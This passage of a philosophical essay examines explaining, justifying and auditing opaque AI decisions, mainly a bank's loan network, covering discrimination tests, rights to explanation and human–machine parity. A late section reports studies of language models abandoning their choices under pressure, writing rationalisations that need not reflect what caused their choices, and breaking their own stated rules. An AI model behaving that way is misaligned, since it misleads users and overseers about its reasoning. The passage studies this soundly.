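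They accept that such explanations can suggest how a phenomenon *might* work, provided other knowledge makes the suggestion worth pursuing. This resembles Duede's point about discovery. They also accept that reliability is enough for someone who only wants to believe a prediction, so their argument doesn't count against the doctor with the chest scan.

### Photographing a black hole

Black hole imaging is a good test of these ideas because nobody can check the images by visiting a black hole. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world into a single instrument almost as wide as the Earth. Because it has few telescopes, its data have large gaps and fit many different images, so an algorithm has to fill the gaps using assumptions, such as how smooth the image is. The analysis is also slow. The team published its first image, of the black hole in the galaxy M87, in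 2019 from observations made in 2017. Neural networks could speed this up, and Doboszewski and Elder ask when astronomers should believe the networks' results.

They answer that astronomers can rely on an opaque network where other methods provide independent checks, and that there is then little need to make it explainable. This fits computational reliabilism, and Oh and Jin could agree with it, as long as the claim is about what the image looks like.

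Doboszewski and Elder see a more serious problem in the simulations. Astronomers learn what is happening around a black hole by comparing images of it with simulations of hot plasma in strong gravity. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, whose appearance changes quickly, they don't fully understand why the simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others. A network trained on these simulations inherits their faults. Even if it reproduced the simulations perfectly, and a faithful explanation showed exactly how, astronomers would learn only about the simulations. This supports Oh and Jin, and adds the simulations as a further step between the explanation and the world.

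The case also shows that reliability can be hard to establish even for a plain image. The doctor's network has been tested against known diagnoses, but astronomers have no black holes whose true appearance is known. They have to rely on agreement between methods, which is good evidence only if the methods don't share their mistakes. If two methods each go wrong in 10% of cases, independently, both will go wrong in only 1%. If both go wrong because they rely on the same faulty simulation, the figure stays at 10%, and their agreement adds no evidence. The doctor has the same problem if she checks her network's diagnosis with a second network trained on the same hospital's records.

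## Justifying a decision to the person it affects

The bank may have excellent evidence that its network predicts defaults, which would justify its belief that the tiler probably wouldn't repay. But that doesn't settle what the bank should tell her. She wants to know whether it was right to refuse her, and she may suspect that the debts mentioned in her letter had little effect on the decision.

### Reasons that move people and reasons that count

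The philosopher Thomas Scanlon (1998) described normative reasons as considerations that count in favour of an action. Jonathan Dancy (2000) warned against treating normative and motivating reasons as two separate kinds of thing. We use "motivating" when asking what moved the agent and "normative" when asking whether the reason was good. The tiler's debts can be both normative and motivating, if they count in favour of refusing her and the officer refuses her because of them.

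Babic and colleagues give an example of an action that can be explained but not justified. John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood. He knows that the donation service tests all the blood it collects, so when its van visits his university, he gives blood to find out whether he is infected. He could ask his doctor for a test instead, but he can't be bothered. His wish for an easy test fully explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he put patients at risk when a doctor's test would have told him just as much.

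The example also works in reverse. Suppose that John is in fact healthy and the local hospital is desperate for his blood type. Then there was a strong normative reason for him to give blood, and he gave it, but not for that reason. In a 1963 paper, Donald Davidson asked what is missing in cases like this, where a person has a reason to do something and does it, but not *because* of that reason. His answer was that the reason has to cause the action. Babic and colleagues say their own argument doesn't depend on whether he was right.

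### Justifying without explaining

Their argument about opaque systems has three steps:

1. To justify a decision to the person it affects, one has to give good normative reasons for it.
2. People can find and assess these reasons without knowing what moved the system that made the decision.
3. So people can justify the decisions of a system that nobody can explain.

They add that people can trust a system that is both reliable and justifiable, even if they don't understand it.

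To support the first step, they point out that a complete explanation of a decision may not justify it. They imagine a simple, transparent program for allocating donated organs that weighs all the right factors but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Because everyone can see how the program works, nobody would accept it.

Babic and colleagues' main example for the second step is Tom, a patient whom an opaque system has placed low in the queue for a kidney. They think that if Tom asks why, the people who run the queue should answer by considering how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how long he would live with it compared with other patients. Those people may also hold that his race or religion must never enter into the decision, whatever the consequences. If Tom's place fits these commitments, they can defend it to him.

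Not every placing would be justified. Suppose the queue has fifty young, healthy Black patients and fifty older white patients in poor health, and the system puts all the white patients first. Tom, who is Black, is in 57th place. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify this, although someone might say that a random draw is fair whatever the result.

They compare the task with the work of an American appeal court. The appeal judges usually accept the trial court's findings of fact, look for legal errors, and ask whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. They may suspect that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor, but they review her written opinion, not her psychology. More than one line of legal reasoning can support the same result, and she may not know what swayed her.

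The comparison is imperfect. The trial judge wrote the reasons that the appeal court reviews, whereas a network produces none, so somebody at the bank has to write them afterwards. Also, appeal judges can safely ignore the trial judge's motives partly because other rules deal with motives earlier. For example, a judge with money at stake in a case isn't allowed to hear it.

### Reasons for the decision or for the decider

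Babic and colleagues see Robbins (2019) as an ally. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, he argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing. He thinks it would be as silly to require AI to be "explicable" in general as it would be to require this of children. A program can block a credit card until the customer confirms a purchase without giving an explanation, but a loan refusal should come with one, whether or not a computer was involved.

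But Robbins asks for more than Babic and colleagues do. He wants the considerations that actually contributed to the result. A chess player might choose a move because it makes the board look balanced, and the move might happen to be the best available. Similarly, a program might label a man dangerous because of his race, and he might in fact be dangerous. In both cases good reasons for the result exist, but Robbins thinks a judge who knew where the label came from should reject it. He concludes that opaque networks shouldn't make decisions that need explaining.

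He also sees a problem with trying to make networks explainable for this purpose. Someone who checks which factors a network considers must already know which ones are acceptable, so she could write the rules herself instead of using the network. Babic and colleagues answer that she might know which factors should count without knowing how much each should count. For example, a law school could agree to consider only college grades and admission test scores, and use a network to find the combination that best predicts who will do well.

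### Two officers refuse the same applicant

Suppose the tiler is Black. Two loan officers, Ellis and Price, each read her file and refuse the loan, citing her debts in identical letters. Ellis refuses everyone with debts like hers, but Price approves white applicants with the same debts. Price has wronged her and Ellis hasn't, even though her debts count equally in favour of refusal in both cases.

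The officers differ in why they decided as they did, in Davidson's sense of "because". A decision is *justifiable* if there are good reasons for it, even if the person who made it acted for quite different ones. If the bank shows only that the tiler's debts were a good reason to refuse her, it has shown that the refusal was justifiable, but not that anyone refused her for that reason.

Sometimes this matters only for the future. The chess player who likes balanced boards will soon blunder, so requiring reliability would rule him out as an adviser. That requirement might not rule out Price, because if Black workers in his town are more likely to lose their jobs, a lender who considers race may predict defaults better than one who doesn't.

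Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that an appeal court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. They call this an extreme exception, but it seems to undermine the second step of their argument. A bribed judge can write a flawless opinion, so the bribe matters because it influenced her decision. Race can matter in the same way, and it influences decisions far more often than bribes do. Their own rule that Tom's race must never enter into the decision is also about what influences the system, so finding good reasons for his place in the queue isn't enough to show that the rule was followed.

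The defence that Tom got his place through a fair draw also depends on whether there was one. A random order would put all fifty white patients first about once in 100,000 trillion trillion draws, so anyone who offered this defence would have to show that a draw took place.

Babic and colleagues could reply that Price's refusal isn't justified even by normative reasons alone. Price has to justify refusing the tiler *while approving white applicants with the same debts*, and the tiler's debts can't justify that difference. This is a good reply, and it fits their view that a justification should cover how a system distributes benefits and harms. But it means that the bank can't justify a refusal from the tiler's file alone, because it also has to know how the same officer or network treats other people.

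The reply doesn't cover an officer who dislikes Black people and enjoys refusing the tiler, but would have refused anyone with her debts. He has treated nobody else better. Some people would say he has wronged her anyway, and others that he has only shown a bad character. The problem hardly arises for a loan network, which presumably doesn't dislike anyone.

A weaker form of the argument can still hold. To justify a refusal, the bank has to show that good reasons support it and that no forbidden factor, such as race or a bribe, determined the outcome. This requires some knowledge of what caused the decision, but much less than a full explanation. The bank could rule out race while knowing almost nothing else about how the network decides.

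### Changing one input

If the network has an input for race, the bank can run altered files again, changing only that entry. Suppose it does this for 2,000 Black applicants whom the network refused, and the network approves 300 of them once the entry reads "white". Race then made the difference in 15% of those refusals. The bank can also identify the 300 people, so the tiler can find out whether she is one of them.

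The bank should test many files, not only hers. Suppose the network refuses every applicant who is Black and every applicant who lives in the south of the city. If the tiler is Black and lives in the south, the network will still refuse her if the bank changes only her race, just as a steady job alone wouldn't have helped the roofer. Changing race in the files of Black applicants from the north would reveal the rule.

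With people, the best available tests are much weaker. For an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to nearly 5,000 invented résumés and sent them to employers in Boston and Chicago. Employers responded to about 9.7% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. This is strong evidence of discrimination, but it can't show which individual decisions depended on race, and neither could giving altered files to several loan officers.

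Discrimination is even harder to detect from records of real decisions. One common test compares how often police searches of different groups find something illegal. A lower rate for one group suggests that the police search its members on weaker evidence, but the rates can differ even when the police apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose officers search everyone with more than a 10% chance of carrying something illegal. The white people they search all have a 12% chance, while half the Black people they search have a 12% chance and half have a 60% chance. Searches will succeed 12% of the time for white people and 36% for Black people, so the police will appear biased against white people.

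Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, found that the usual test indicated discrimination against white people in a third of California's large police agencies. They propose a stricter test that compares both how often officers make a decision about each group and how those decisions turn out. Using this test, they found consistent discrimination against racial minorities.

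Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect for this reason. Human decisions are so ambiguous that courts often can't tell whether anyone has discriminated. In *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020), the same researchers write that an algorithm has to be far more specific, so outsiders can examine what it does. But the researchers also warn that algorithms, as used today, can increase the risk of discrimination, and they say the benefits depend on suitable legal requirements. If the bank deletes its old networks or lets nobody test them, the tiler is no better off than she was with Price.

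### When another input stands in for race

Most lenders don't give their models the applicant's race, so there is no entry for race to change. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) point out that standard audits of such models will usually find, correctly, that race had no direct effect. The models may still disadvantage Black applicants through other inputs, such as home addresses in a segregated city.

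Suppose a network approves every loan applicant in the north of a city and refuses every applicant in the south, although all of them are equally likely to repay.

| | North (approved) | South (refused) | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Black applicants | 20 | 80 | 20% |

An auditor who compares Black and white applicants from the same district will find no difference and miss the problem, because everyone in a district gets the same answer. Jung and colleagues describe a similar real case. Duke Power, an American company, required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. In 1971 the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with how well people did the job. A statistician who compared only employees with the same education could have missed the harm.

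Jung and colleagues suggest comparing people who pose the same risk. They first use all the available information to estimate each person's risk, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Then they compare decisions across races, adjusting for risk and nothing else:

gap = average over all risks r of [P(approved | Black, r) − P(approved | white, r)]

In the example, the gap is 20% − 80%, or −60 percentage points. The address affects the comparison only as far as it helps predict who will repay, and here it doesn't help.

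They applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. The police frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, a gap of 13 to 14 points. Adjusting for everything the officers had recorded reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points. But the records included items such as "furtive movements", which were related to race but did little to predict who had a weapon. Adjusting only for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon gave a gap of about 15 points. This is larger than the unadjusted gap because the white people they stopped were more likely to be armed than the Black and Hispanic people.

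The method depends on good estimates of risk, which are hard to get. The police know whether someone had a weapon only if they searched him, and a bank learns whether someone would have repaid only if it lent him the money. Jung and colleagues calculated how wrong their estimates would have to be to change the result. Large gaps remained even if the estimates were off, on average, by half the overall rate at which frisks found weapons.

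Even perfect estimates would leave a moral question open. *How I Would have been Differently Treated* discusses an imaginary program, SUNDIAL, that wrongly labels people of one race as risky more often than others because of the pattern of arrests in its data. In one version, racist policing caused the pattern, since the police went into mostly Black schools and never into mostly white ones. In the other, the pattern was a coincidence. According to the paper, only the first program is a candidate for wrongful discrimination, though the second may also be unfair. The two programs could have the same weights and give everyone the same score. If the paper is right, no test that changes inputs could distinguish them, and an auditor would have to investigate where the data came from.

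### What an applicant can do with an explanation

So far the tiler has needed an explanation only to check that nothing improper influenced the refusal. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people also need explanations to look after their own interests. She begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he is charged with or what the rules are. He can't obey rules he doesn't know, contest a mistake in applying them, or argue for better ones. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things *informed self-advocacy*. She thinks institutions with power over people who can't avoid them are neither fair nor legitimate unless those people have this ability.

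Following Scanlon, she holds that a right must protect a weighty and widespread interest, that the interest must need this protection, and that the burden of protecting it must be tolerable. She uses the case of Kyle Behm to show that people need explanations and not just evidence that something is wrong. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. Unless they were told why the employers thought the test was relevant, they wouldn't know whether there was anything to complain about.

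The right Vredenburgh defends is more modest than its name suggests. Institutions would have to state their rules in general terms, give the main reasons for them, say what people can do to meet them, and provide free experts to help people understand all this. They wouldn't usually have to reveal why they reached a particular decision. Her example is an Australian program that sent people notices of supposed welfare debts. The program assumed that each person had earned her annual income evenly across the year. A fruit picker who earned 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13 would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which she had rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without seeing how the program had handled their own case.

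Vredenburgh therefore agrees with Babic and colleagues about much of this, but she insists that the rules an institution gives people be, at least approximately, the ones it uses. Suppose the bank correctly tells the tiler that her debts are a good normative reason to refuse her, but it actually refused her because its network counted her address against her. She spends two years paying off the debts and applies again, and the bank refuses her again because of her address.

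It is less clear that banks can meet this requirement with a large network. Vredenburgh thinks explanation methods can supply the general rules with little effort, but simple summaries often leave out how factors combine, as the roofer's did. She also wants people to learn what generally causes good outcomes, such as repaying a loan, rather than how the model processes its inputs. This advice will help the tiler only if the network responds to those causes. If it responds to her address, she could become an excellent borrower and still not get a loan. When the stakes are high and a decision imposes a harm or denies an entitlement, Vredenburgh would forbid procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to satisfy them.

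Philosophers disagree about whether there is a right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming paper, argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, there isn't. But Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that the public must be able to know how those who govern use their power, and to challenge it if necessary. On his view, an opaque system may be objectionable even if everyone it affects is content with the result.

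### The officer who never opened the file

A third loan officer, Moss, refuses the tiler without opening her file because he wants to go to lunch. Her debts would have justified a refusal, and her race played no part in it. Moss would have refused anyone whose file was on top of the pile, so he hasn't treated her worse than other applicants either. She can still complain that he didn't consider her application.

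David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl made this kind of complaint central to a 2023 paper in *Philosophical Studies*. They argue that decision-makers owe a duty of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system can violate it. The duty concerns both what decision-makers find out and how they act on it. The bank must have given the relevant facts their proper weight, so showing that no forbidden factor made the difference is not enough.

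The bank can test part of this without looking inside the network. If it changes the debts and income in many files and the network's decisions hardly change, the network isn't using these facts, and the bank is treating its applicants much as Moss does. If the decisions change in sensible ways, the bank has some evidence that the network gives these facts roughly the weight they deserve, even if nobody knows how.

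But these tests cover only the facts the network receives. Suppose the tiler borrowed the money to pay for her mother's care, which ended in the spring, and she explains this in a letter. Ellis could read the letter and decide that her debts are a poor guide to the future. If the network's form has no place for her explanation, the bank can consider it only by having someone who can change the decision read the letter.

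## Whether people and machines should meet the same standard

If the tiler complains that nobody can explain the network's refusal, the bank may reply that nobody could fully explain the loan officer's refusals either. This is the idea behind the *parity argument*, which holds that machines need be no more transparent than people, because people are opaque too. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets the argument out in three steps before criticising it:

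1. Opaque machines are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, then the demand that opaque machines be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So the demand is mistaken.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

### The case for a single standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan support a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, but object to the kind of explanation some regulators want. In 2018 a House of Lords committee said that nobody should use an AI system that could greatly affect a person's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human decision-makers can't meet this standard either.

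Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. Her friends would accept this explanation, which takes Dennett's intentional stance, and would have no use for a list of what her neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues think official decisions are explained in the same way. A judge explains a sentence by what she believed about the offence and the law, and nobody asks how her brain weighed one factor against another. They conclude that people are owed the same kind of explanation when a machine does similar work, such as which factors counted and how much, or what would have changed the result. An insurer's program could show a driver that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if he had done at most a tenth of his driving at night.

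Someone might object that officials often decide in groups, whose members have to justify their views to one another. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this guarantees good justifications. They cite a 1978 study in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she gave a reason, even the empty one that she had to make copies. But the empty reason worked only for small favours. When she had twenty pages to copy, it helped no more than giving no reason.

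In their view, the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides. Parole decisions need regular performance checks, whether a person or a program makes them, while a program that recommends films may need only a certificate. But they think a higher standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

### Two ways to measure transparency

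Whether machines are at least as transparent as people depends on how one measures transparency. One measure is how well a system describes its own decisions. In the studies compared earlier, people and some language models, at least after training, did this roughly equally well. The bank's loan network can't describe its decisions at all and depends on a separate program such as LIME. By this measure, the first premise is true of only some machines.

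Judged by how much an outsider can find out, machines do better, since the bank can rerun its network on altered files. This supports the first premise but makes the second less plausible, because a bank that can easily learn more about its network than about its officers may have a duty to do so.

The philosopher Uwe Peters (2022) points out that the evidence for human opacity is also too weak to support the argument. It shows that people are *often* wrong about their reasons, but they may still usually be right for some kinds of decision. The study of choices between homes, published later, seems to have found one such kind.

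### The feeling of understanding a judge

People seem to worry less about human opacity than about machine opacity. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner suggest that this is partly because people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. They asked about 1,200 people how well they understood the way a judge estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, a recruiter assesses video interviews, or a radiologist diagnoses disease from scans. Some rated their understanding of the human expert, and others rated their understanding of an algorithm that did the same job. Half gave their rating straight away, while the other half first had to explain in detail how the decision was made.

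| | Human, before explaining | Human, after | Algorithm, before explaining | Algorithm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Job interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Medical scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

In every case, ratings were lower after an attempt to explain, but the difference was roughly two to three times as large for the humans.

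Bonezzi and colleagues thought people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume other people make it the same way. To test this, they told some people that ordinary people find it easy to estimate a defendant's risk, and told others that it is very hard. The first group rated their understanding of a judge at 4.64, and the second group rated theirs at 3.76. The two groups rated their understanding of an algorithm almost equally, at 3.96 and 3.99. In another experiment, people who had first listed ways they differed from a radiologist lost less confidence when they tried to explain the radiologist's decisions.

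These ratings measure confidence, and people may understand something without being able to explain it. Imagining oneself in another person's place also sometimes works. A woman who knows that a firm handshake would impress her may be right that it impresses recruiters. Even after trying to explain, people rated their understanding of recruiters 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm, and some of that difference may reflect real knowledge.

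Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that it may be harmful to hold algorithms to a higher standard than less accurate people whom we only think we understand. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, accepts this but adds that someone has to show, for each field, that the algorithms are more accurate.

But the experiments also weaken the parity argument. Its second premise relies on our accepting human decision-makers as they are. If we accept them partly because we overestimate how well we understand them, our acceptance is poor evidence that they are transparent enough. We could equally conclude that judges should explain more, since treating people and machines alike doesn't determine how high the common standard should be.

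The argument also doesn't excuse secrecy. Bonezzi and colleagues describe the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in 2013 to driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. A court sentenced him to six years, partly because an algorithm rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that he couldn't find out how the algorithm had rated him because it was proprietary. He couldn't have read the judge's brain either, but nobody was keeping that from him, whereas the company could have published its formula.

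### Stable, uniform and safe

Hill attacks the second premise. He thinks we should judge hidden processes by what they are likely to do. Human minds evolved slowly in similar surroundings, so their hidden processes are fairly stable, uniform and safe. Networks change quickly, and their developers train them on different data for different goals. Some writers on AI fear that a machine might follow its instructions in a strange way, such as by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would do. If the machine also gave plausible reasons for its actions, as people do, those reasons would only hide the danger.

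Hill makes a similar point about discrimination. Human racism takes familiar forms, whereas a network might discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for. Hill denies that this is a double standard. He thinks that if some people differed from one another as much as networks do, and changed as fast, we shouldn't trust them with our decisions either.

A defender of parity can question each of the three properties. A network whose weights no longer change is more stable than Goldberg's clinicians, who often departed from their usual way of rating. Being familiar doesn't make prejudice safe. Prejudice can also be hard to see, and researchers needed thousands of invented résumés to measure it in hiring.

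Uniformity can also make mistakes worse. Suppose the tiler is a good risk, but each of ten loan officers at different banks has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten banks use the same network, with a 20% chance of wrongly refusing her, the chance that all ten refuse her is 20%. The variety among machines that worries Hill would make it less likely that every bank refuses her.

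The defender can add that transparency is only one way to find out whether a system is safe, and that testing may work better. This reply works well for the loan network, which can only approve or refuse, and the bank can test it on as many files as it likes. The reply is weaker for a system that can act in many ways in situations nobody has tested. We have long experience of how people behave in unfamiliar situations, and much less of how a new kind of machine does. For such a system, Hill seems right that we have more reason to look inside the machine.

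### When beliefs and desires are not enough

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that machines should meet a higher standard in two kinds of situation. In the first, the fault lies in a system's design. On Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, a false sensor reading of the plane's angle led an automatic stability system to push the nose down, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. Engineers most needed to know that the system relied heavily on a single sensor. Saying that the system believed the nose was too high and wanted to lower it would leave this out.

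Günther and Kasirzadeh think we should make important decisions as transparent as we reasonably can. We can inspect and change a program's design more easily than a brain's, so under this principle programs should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

A defender of parity could accept the principle and deny that it is a double standard, since crash investigators look for faults in people as well as machines. They ask whether the pilot was ill or exhausted, not only what he believed. But accepting the principle means giving up the claim that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are always enough. The stability system is also a limited example, because engineers wrote its rules, and someone who read its design could see that it depended on one sensor. Faults are seldom so easy to see in the weights of a large learned network.

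The second kind of situation involves a network that nobody can describe in terms of beliefs. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine one that detects dogs in pictures from the colours of 1,200 points. Deep inside, it might compute a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of one point, written as a number. This quantity might decide whether the network reports a dog, but no ordinary belief corresponds to it. Explanation methods can offer an approximation in words, but we may not be able to check whether it is faithful. They conclude that people have to explain such a network by its design.

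This objection seems to set too high a standard for the intentional stance, which attributes beliefs on the basis of behaviour. We say that Mary believes she spent too much without finding a sentence about money in her neurons. If the network is right about nearly every picture, we can predict its behaviour well by saying "it thinks there is a dog", whatever it computes inside. The objection is stronger when the network makes a strange mistake, because then its apparent beliefs and goals no longer predict what it does. Researchers have also since described some internal features of language models, such as one for Texas, and tested those descriptions by changing the features. So we may later be able to describe a network that nobody can describe today.

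### Reasons as commitments

Peters has a different objection to the parity argument. He argues that when a person gives a reason for a decision, she also commits to acting on it later. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected a man because he lacked experience, and soon afterwards she hires someone with even less. Her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, people tend to make later decisions that fit the reasons they have given, a process philosophers call *mindshaping*. A reason that was false when someone gave it can therefore become true of their later decisions.

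Peters finds support in follow-ups to the experiment with the swapped photographs. When researchers showed people the same pairs of faces again, those who had accepted a swap tended to choose the face they had defended, not the one they had first picked. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate policy statements, then secretly reversed some of the answers. Many people didn't notice, and explained why they held a view they had just rejected. Their opinions were still different a week later, especially if they had given arguments for the reversed answer. Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites a related experiment in which reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote.

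An explanation program such as LIME can't affect the network it describes. Peters imagines a network that predicts reoffending from ethnicity in a place where ethnicity and age are correlated. If the program reports that the network uses age, its explanation will stay false until a programmer corrects it. But a parole officer who wrongly said that he relied on age might then start relying on it.

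This commitment makes his later decisions more transparent, but not the one he is explaining. If the tiler's handwriting led the loan officer to refuse her, judging other applicants by their debts doesn't make her debts the cause. His commitment would help her only if she paid off her debts and applied again. In the experiments, people also became consistent with answers researchers had invented, so their consistency doesn't show that their first explanation was accurate.

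Peters also infers that people usually keep to their reasons, since others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. This is weak evidence, because someone has to compare several decisions to notice an inconsistency. Price, who approved white applicants with debts like the tiler's, could go on for years citing debt as his reason if nobody compared his files. Peters does expect people to keep to their reasons most reliably where colleagues check one another's decisions, as in medicine and the courts, and he doesn't claim that people are always more transparent than machines.

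### Whether language models keep to their reasons

Peters was writing about explanation programs that are separate from the system they explain. A language model writes both the decision and the explanation, and it can read both for the rest of the conversation. Its explanation could therefore influence its later decisions.

A model's earlier answers affect its later ones. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and let it answer again. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when they hid it.

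Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied whether an answer to one question affects the answer to a different one. He took 22 models and put "yes" or "no" in the model's own turn as its reply to a question such as whether chess is a sport. Then he asked a related question, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. He measured the effect as

coupling = L(yes to the second question, after "yes") − L(yes to the second question, after "no")

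where L is the logarithm of the odds. If the chance of a second "yes" is 70% after a first "yes" and 50% after a first "no", the coupling is ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.5/0.5), or about 0.85. A negative coupling means that a first "yes" makes a second "yes" less likely.

Across 3,600 pairs of questions, each model's first answer shifted its second. The effect depended largely on one pattern of internal activity in each model, and when Armstrong removed that pattern, at most 17% of the effect remained. Sometimes the second answer shifted away from the first, which can be consistent, since a model that has called chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But in one model, changing only the general instructions at the start of the conversation reversed the first answer's effect. If the model were treating that answer as a commitment, new instructions shouldn't reverse its effect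 unless they changed what the questions meant.

Models can also give up their choices easily. Wu had fifteen models choose the better of two responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of them almost always objected. But when he correctly stated their choice and pressed them to change it, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. A recruiter who abandoned her reasons whenever an applicant complained wouldn't be committed to them in Peters's sense.

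A model's explanation may match its choice because the choice was already in the conversation when the model wrote the explanation. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a model that is told to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". If the model later gives the number as 7, this doesn't show that it had chosen 7 when it wrote "DONE". Once "7" is in the conversation, the model can write a reason for choosing it, but that reason may not have caused the choice.

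The bank's model would probably handle each application in a new conversation, without access to what it had told the tiler. *Self-CTRL* tests this harder case, where a model states a rule in one conversation and acts in another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated a rule against answering requests that promoted discrimination, yet complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers. The researchers then rewarded models when their rules and behaviour matched. When training changed the rules to fit the behaviour, the accuracy with which a second model predicted refusals rose from 36% to 92%. Changing the behaviour instead reduced failures on a test of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%.

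So developers can train a model to keep to its stated rules better, even when it can't see them. Peters's contrast therefore depends on how people build and use a system, and isn't a permanent difference between people and machines. People also learn to keep their word through years of correction. However, the training used general rules, and the other experiments mostly concerned bare answers or preferences. None of them had a model explain one decision and then checked whether it applied the same reason to the next case. A researcher could test this by having a model refuse the tiler and give her debts as the reason, then giving it files in which debts and trade point to different decisions. If the model relied on debts more when it could see its explanation than when it couldn't, the explanation would be working somewhat like a commitment.

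### Comparing machines with experts

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks both sides compare machines with the wrong people. We expect ordinary people to explain serious decisions in terms most people can follow, but we don't expect this of specialists. A patient can reasonably accept her doctor's judgment even if she can't follow the evidence, because examinations and licences give her reason to trust the doctor. Ross argues that similar institutions might justify relying on an opaque machine.

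This doesn't permit machines to be opaque whenever they are accurate. Drawing on the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 account of when to defer to experts, Ross proposes three conditions for using an opaque system where it could seriously affect people: neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale required, no transparent model could practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque system well enough in the time available. Many systems already in use would not meet all three. If a short list of rules predicts repayment as well as the bank's network does, the network fails the second condition, even if it is as accurate as the best loan officer.

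The comparison with doctors is less favourable to machines than it first appears. A doctor's reasoning is opaque to her patient, but other doctors can question it, and her examiners did so before she qualified. A large network may be opaque to everyone, so its examiners have to rely mostly on its results. That can be enough when the results are soon known, as they are when people sort chicks by sex. A bank has less evidence, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

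Ross also thinks that people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy. This fits a patient who wants the right diagnosis better than it fits the tiler. Even if she trusted the bank's network completely, she would still need to know what to change before applying again.

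## Who answers for an opaque system's decision

Suppose the bank's refusal was a mistake. The tiler would have repaid the loan, and without a van she loses a contract. She can't take her complaint to the network, so she wants to know who has to explain the refusal to her, who is to blame for it, and whether anyone has to pay for her loss. People use "responsible" for all three.

### Character, reasons and blame

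In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), the philosopher David Shoemaker argued that moral responsibility comes in three kinds. A decision is *attributable* to someone if it expresses her character. She is *answerable* for it if others can rightly ask for her reasons. She is *accountable* for it if they can rightly hold it against her, with anger or a penalty. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, matches these kinds to three things people care about in one another: character, judgment, and regard for others.

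Price, the officer who approved white applicants with debts like the tiler's, is responsible in all three ways. His refusal shows what he is like, she can demand that he defend it, and she can resent his contempt for her. But his letter was identical to Ellis's, so we can tell which refusal expresses prejudice only by finding out why each man refused her. Judging attributability therefore requires some knowledge of how the decision was made, and so does blame, because it depends on how the decider regarded her. Establishing legal liability to pay often requires much less knowledge, since the law sometimes makes people pay when they have shown no disregard for anyone.

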